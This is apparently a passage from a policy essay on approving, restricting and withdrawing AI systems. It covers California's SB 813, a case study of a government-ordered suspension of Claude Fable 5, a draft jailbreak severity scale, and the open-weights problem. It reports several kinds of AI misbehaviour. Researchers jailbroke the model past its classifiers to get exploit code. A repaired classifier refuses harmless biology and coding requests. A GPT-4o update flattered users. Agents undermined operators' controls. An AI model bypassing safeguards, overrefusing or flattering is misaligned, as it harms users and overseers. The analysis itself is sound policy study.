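California considered such a liability shield and then abandoned it. The first AI version of the state's SB 813 would have provided "civil immunity" for harm from certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how legislators weakened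 the protection in stages.

| Version | Effect if someone harmed by the AI sues |
|---|---|
| Early bill | Certification at the time of the injury is an affirmative defence, which lets the developer defeat the claim by proving it was certified |
| Revised bill | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person can try to rebut |
| Enacted law | An audit is evidence that the court may weigh, but it does not decide the case |

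California's governor signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the statute, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but will not approve any AI system. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements. Nobody needs an audit to release an AI system in California, so an auditor that found serious faults could not stop the release.

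The enacted wording makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed", whether or not the system passed, so a developer could cite an audit without having fixed the faults it found. A court would presumably want to see the findings. The law bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but it lets the company under audit pay its auditor. In Gujarat, that arrangement produced false pollution reports when plants also chose their auditors.

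New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines for violations. The Act does not set up a process for the state to approve individual models, so there is no approval for the state to revoke or for a developer to rely on in court. A developer might still cite its compliance with the Act as a sign that it had been careful.

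In American medical device law, an injured patient's right to sue the manufacturer can depend on how the device was approved. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), which compares a device with an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred claims over a catheter that had gone through the FDA's much more demanding premarket approval. If legislators gave AI developers a legal defence based on approval, they would have good reason to make the same distinction. A conditional approval rests on evidence that the approver considers incomplete, so it is a weak basis for barring an injured person's claim.

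### Why permissions need protection

Companies and users need to be able to rely on a permission. A hospital will not train its staff on a system that the government could ban next week without giving a reason. A small supplier with a safe product may be unable to reconstruct training data records that no law required it to keep. It would be unfair to demand immediate compliance with standards that legislators themselves delivered late.

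Notice and a right to reply also protect against misuse of power. The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude without relying on a finding that the model had made dangerous errors. Officials who have to state the facts behind a withdrawal will find it harder to punish a company for a political disagreement, and the company's reply may correct an honest mistake.

A legal defence can also serve safety, because fewer developers might pay for a thorough audit if it brought them no advantage in court. The early California bill was attractive for this reason, and the enacted law may show whether a weaker incentive is enough.

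These reasons justify time to adapt and a fair hearing, but not leaving an untested system alone indefinitely. In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof that drugs were effective as well as safe, and it applied the requirement to drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with most of 3,443 older products and found 1,051 of them, about 30%, ineffective. Had Congress exempted older drugs, patients might have kept taking the ineffective ones. But the review took more than 20 years, so a duty to assess old products needs staff and deadlines.

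### Three remedies compared

Phased compliance gives existing systems a later deadline instead of a lasting exemption. The EU already does this for general-purpose models and for public authorities. It could require the hiring company to report serious incidents immediately, test for discrimination within a year, and complete a conformity assessment within two or three. The early steps are cheap and would show regulators which systems to examine first. The cost of compliance falls mainly on small suppliers, some of which would withdraw useful products rather than pay for the assessment. Legislators can also postpone a deadline, as the 2026 amendment did, so they should make the early duties start even if the later ones are delayed.

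When a danger is urgent, it makes sense to let an authority act first and review its decision soon afterwards. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product. In an emergency the authority may act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. The 2026 amendment applies the same safeguards to the AI Office. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used older law to act this quickly, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT went offline in the country and returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data.

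An official may issue an emergency order on a false alarm, or a temporary ban may last for years because nobody reviews it. An emergency order should therefore expire on a set date unless the regulator justifies an extension. It also needs a fallback, such as hospital doctors who can still write medical orders themselves.

The third remedy is legal protection that ends when its conditions lapse. The early California bill partly did this, because certification counted only if it was current when the injury occurred. But a certificate can be current even if the developer has missed a study or removed a safeguard. A stronger rule would let a developer use the defence only if it proved that it was meeting every condition on the day of the injury and had disclosed the dangers it knew about. The device cases contain a similar limit, since patients can still bring some claims that a manufacturer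 broke the FDA's requirements. However, courts would have to decide whether each condition was met, so the defence would give developers less certainty.

Phased compliance is the best general remedy for grandfathering because it applies to every system, whether or not an accident has happened. It does little in an emergency, so regulators also need the second remedy. The third is useful only where legislators have decided to offer a legal defence.

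A buyer can secure some of this by contract before the law requires it. If the hospital's drafting system counts as a high-risk medical device, its supplier could be exempt from the high-risk duties because it released the system before August 2028. The hospital could still require the supplier to meet those duties by that date and to treat every replacement of the model as a significant change. The supplier might charge more or refuse, and one hospital has limited bargaining power, but several hospitals buying together could reasonably insist on these terms.

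## Withdrawing an approval from a system in use

A right to withdraw an AI system may come from a contract, a statute or the hospital's own record, but it protects people only when someone exercises it. That person will usually have to act on a first report that may be wrong, while others are still using the system.

### Seven steps

Suppose that in March 2027 a pharmacist stops two drafts in one week that give the full dose of a blood thinner to patients with kidney failure. Neither patient received the drug, so none of the triggers in the hospital's record has occurred. Omar Reid, the chief pharmacist, still has to respond, and he could do so in this order:

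1. Confirm the finding. A second pharmacist rechecks both orders, saves the drafts with the model's version number, and runs the same cases again before the supplier can change anything.
2. Grade its severity. Reid considers how badly a patient could be hurt, how many patients are exposed, and how likely a tired pharmacist is to miss the error.
3. Choose between restriction and full withdrawal. He can block drafts of blood thinners for patients with kidney failure, or stop all drafting.
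4. Switch to the fallback. Doctors write the affected orders themselves, and pharmacists recheck active orders of the same kind.
5. Tell users. The wards, the supplier and other hospitals with the same version learn what went wrong, what to do now, and what nobody knows yet.
6. Set conditions for return. Reid writes down which test the repaired system must pass, who will judge the result, and when.
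7. Record what was learned. The hospital adds the new defeater to its approval and asks why the earlier tests missed it.

Reid may have to restrict the system before he has finished confirming the finding. The wards write about 60 such orders a year, so if he spends two days checking, there is a 28% chance that another will come up in that time. If he blocks those drafts, the doctors will have to write only about one order by hand every six days, so he should block them at once. If his only option were to stop all drafting, he would have more reason to spend an afternoon checking first.

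A restriction works only if somebody can identify the cases it covers. The ordering software can block these drafts if it has each patient's kidney results. If it doesn't, Reid has to stop all of them.

The test for returning the model to use should target the problem that led to its withdrawal. By the rule of three, the repaired model would have to handle 300 past orders of this kind correctly to show that its error rate on them is below 1%. The three wards would take five years to produce that many, so the hospital would need records from elsewhere.

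US agencies have given similar advice on a narrower problem, AI agents that undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. Under the ten voluntary practices described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. Withdrawing a released product is harder because customers have to adjust too.

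### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems designed to detect dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic also said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had revealed no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

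Anthropic had warned at the release that users would probably find narrower jailbreaks, but there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that the model's safeguards could fail. He was answering a government request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retold reporting by Politico. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

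Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the problem was narrow. Officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

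The programmer Simon Willison recorded when he lost access to Fable by using a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message contained an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

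### The government's grounds and Anthropic's answer

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

Other officials gave their reasons to journalists. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* describes an earlier dispute over Mythos. Officials had approved access for 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more already had it. They said Anthropic took days to name the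 others, one of which was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name.

The officials therefore had two complaints that needed different remedies. A better classifier could repair Fable's safeguards, but it could not show who had received Mythos. One official told reporters that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had dealt with both complaints.

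Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding was not dangerous. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report on the bypass and thought the model was doing ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*, which cited The Atlantic.

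If those tests were sound, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new help. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison covers only the answers the researchers obtained. On 12 June officials could not know whether the same technique would produce more dangerous answers, though Anthropic later concluded that it did not.

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, evaluated both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of their view, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. If the original safeguards deserved that description, the bypass alone was a weak reason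 to keep the model offline for long.

### The return, and what users lost

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use it. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

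Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence about that technique but little evidence about undiscovered ones. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release.

Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model refusing basic biology questions. During the suspension, security staff had lost a tool for finding faults in their own software. More than 100 security executives and experts asked the government to ease the restrictions, according to The Coffman Chronicle, citing the Associated Press.

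### Fast, but early and blunt

The case is strong evidence that a developer can switch off a widely used hosted model within hours, but much weaker evidence that customers can manage without it. Fable had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it. The Pentagon, by contrast, took 220 days to stop using Claude. Opus 4.8 had also been answering Fable's blocked requests since the release, so the fallback was already in daily use.

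The early date also counts in the government's favour. When stopping a system does little harm, a weak suspicion can justify stopping it. In an emergency, it is defensible for officials to suspend the system first and test the finding over the next two weeks.

The order's scope is harder to defend. Officials feared misuse in cybersecurity, but the order removed the model for every purpose and restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. The company could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier. That would have kept Fable available for most other work, although it would have relied on the kind of safeguard officials had just come to doubt.

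Reddie traces the bluntness to export law, which governments designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. Fable stayed on servers while people around the world used it, so it was unclear what counted as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a similar order narrower, but restricting dangerous tasks would still target the danger more precisely.

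### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed the need for a common way to grade jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
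| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work or remains secret | It is already public |

In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. This helps with a narrow, secret jailbreak that exposes a grave flaw in widely used software, because addition alone could rate it too low.

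A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 whatever its other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too. This means Anthropic proposed a scale whose first criterion reflects its own argument to the government. The criterion is still sensible, because suspending one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

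The weakness is that capability gain can fall whether the danger shrinks or spreads. With Log4Shell, the danger shrank because defenders learned how to find and repair the flaw. If several developers release models that can all find new flaws, the score for each model's jailbreak also falls, but the danger has spread. Assessors could reduce this problem, which comes from using competitors as a baseline, by recording the total harm an attacker could do as well as the gain over other tools.

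The scale also lacks a rule for when to withdraw a model. Anthropic committed to starting preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but these could fall far short of suspending the model. Developers and governments could agree on an action and a deadline for each level, such as blocking a technique within a week at level 2, restricting the affected tasks within a day at level 3, and suspending the model within hours at level 4 if nothing narrower works.

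In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, which security engineers use to score software flaws.

### Emergency restrictions can drift too

On 26 June 2026, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", NDTV Profit (2026) reported. OpenAI has a commercial interest in fewer limits, but the worry is reasonable because an emergency restriction, like a conditional approval, can remain in place after the evidence no longer supports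 it, especially if officials fear blame for lifting it.

The six parts of an approval can be used to check a restriction. Lutnick's order of 12 June lacked several of them.

| Part | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Claim | The letter stated no specific danger |
| Evidence | None in the letter; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| Scope | Two named models and every foreign national, in any country |
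| Conditions | Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access |
| Expiry date | None; the order applied "until further notice" |
| Rule for lifting it | A procedure for licence applications, but no stated finding that would end the restriction |

The order ended after 18 days because officials chose to lift it. If they had lost interest, it would have stayed in force. The limit on GPT-5.6 also ended quickly, when OpenAI released the models more widely in July. The Center for AI Safety still expected government involvement in frontier releases to become normal, even though the June executive order had created only a voluntary framework.

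It is hard to recognise when a restriction has lasted too long, because nobody can observe that a model would have been safe if nobody is using it, and people who would have benefited may never know. Officials should therefore be able to impose a restriction on a suspicion, but should need stronger evidence each time they extend it. A first order could last 14 days and require a confirmed finding for renewal.

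The same test applies to Fable's new classifier, a restriction with no published end date. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. To show whether it has, Anthropic would need to publish how many harmless requests the classifier blocks and how many attacks it stops.

### A flattering chatbot and a driverless car

OpenAI more smoothly withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after the update made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

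OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then published an account of what its tests had missed and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. The withdrawal was easy because the previous version still worked and users had known it for months. The later removal of GPT-4o itself was harder because it left attached users without the model they wanted.

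California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise was harder. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

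The department said that Cruise first showed department staff a video that ended when the car stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by the company reported later that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Confirming the finding therefore depended on a record that Cruise controlled. An approval should require its holder to hand over complete logs and video within a fixed time after an accident.

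The department let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver. Unlike the order on Fable, this restriction depended on something anyone could check, whether a person was in the driving seat. The department also told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software but never regained its driverless permits in California. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

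| System | Who withdrew it | Time to withdrawal | What took over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, under a government order | About a day after Amazon's warning | Opus 4.8 | Returned after 19 days with a new classifier |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Rollback began three days after full release | The previous version | OpenAI abandoned the update |
| Cruise driverless cars | California's motor vehicle department | 22 days after the crash | Other transport; Cruise could test with safety drivers | Driverless permits never restored |

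These withdrawals were quick partly because each system had a ready substitute. Three cases are too few to show how much that mattered compared with the strength of the evidence or the willingness of the people in charge to act.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on computers it controls. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, but other people had copies and reposted them.

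If the developer revoked the licence, a hospital would probably stop using the model, but a criminal would not. The developer could also publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. Anthropic repaired Fable by adding a classifier on its own servers, but a person running a downloaded model can leave such a classifier out. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, often cheaply.

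An order against one company's hosted model is therefore of limited use if published models can do the same thing. Kimi K2.7 reproduced Amazon's result in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of other Kimi models, and no American order could recall copies of those weights.

The first approval has to be stricter if the developer will publish the model's weights, because it can't withdraw them later. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1 million of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and would discover the flaw and withdraw the model after 20 days, the expected harm is $1 million. If it publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the expected harm is about $55 million. To reduce that to $1 million, the developer would have to lower the chance of the flaw from 5% to about 0.09%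 before release. People could also keep using stolen weights after a hosted model is withdrawn, so the approval of a hosted model depends on the developer's security too.

Publishing weights also has safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model directly. A hospital could keep the exact version it had tested, and no supplier or government could switch it off overnight. These benefits may outweigh the risk when even a modified model could do little damage.

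For a more capable model, the developer has to gather the evidence before publication that it could gather later under a conditional approval. It should remove the safeguards itself and train the model to be as dangerous as it can, since others may do so. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety tests and trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Sam Altman explained the delay by pointing out that nobody can pull weights back once they are released.

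A developer can also host a model for a year before deciding whether to publish its weights. That year would reveal some faults while the developer could still withdraw the model, but a good record with classifiers in place would not show how the model behaves without them. An approver who accepts "safe enough for now" for a hosted model should not accept it as grounds for publishing the weights, because no one could enforce the expiry date, the triggers or the withdrawal rule on downloaded copies.
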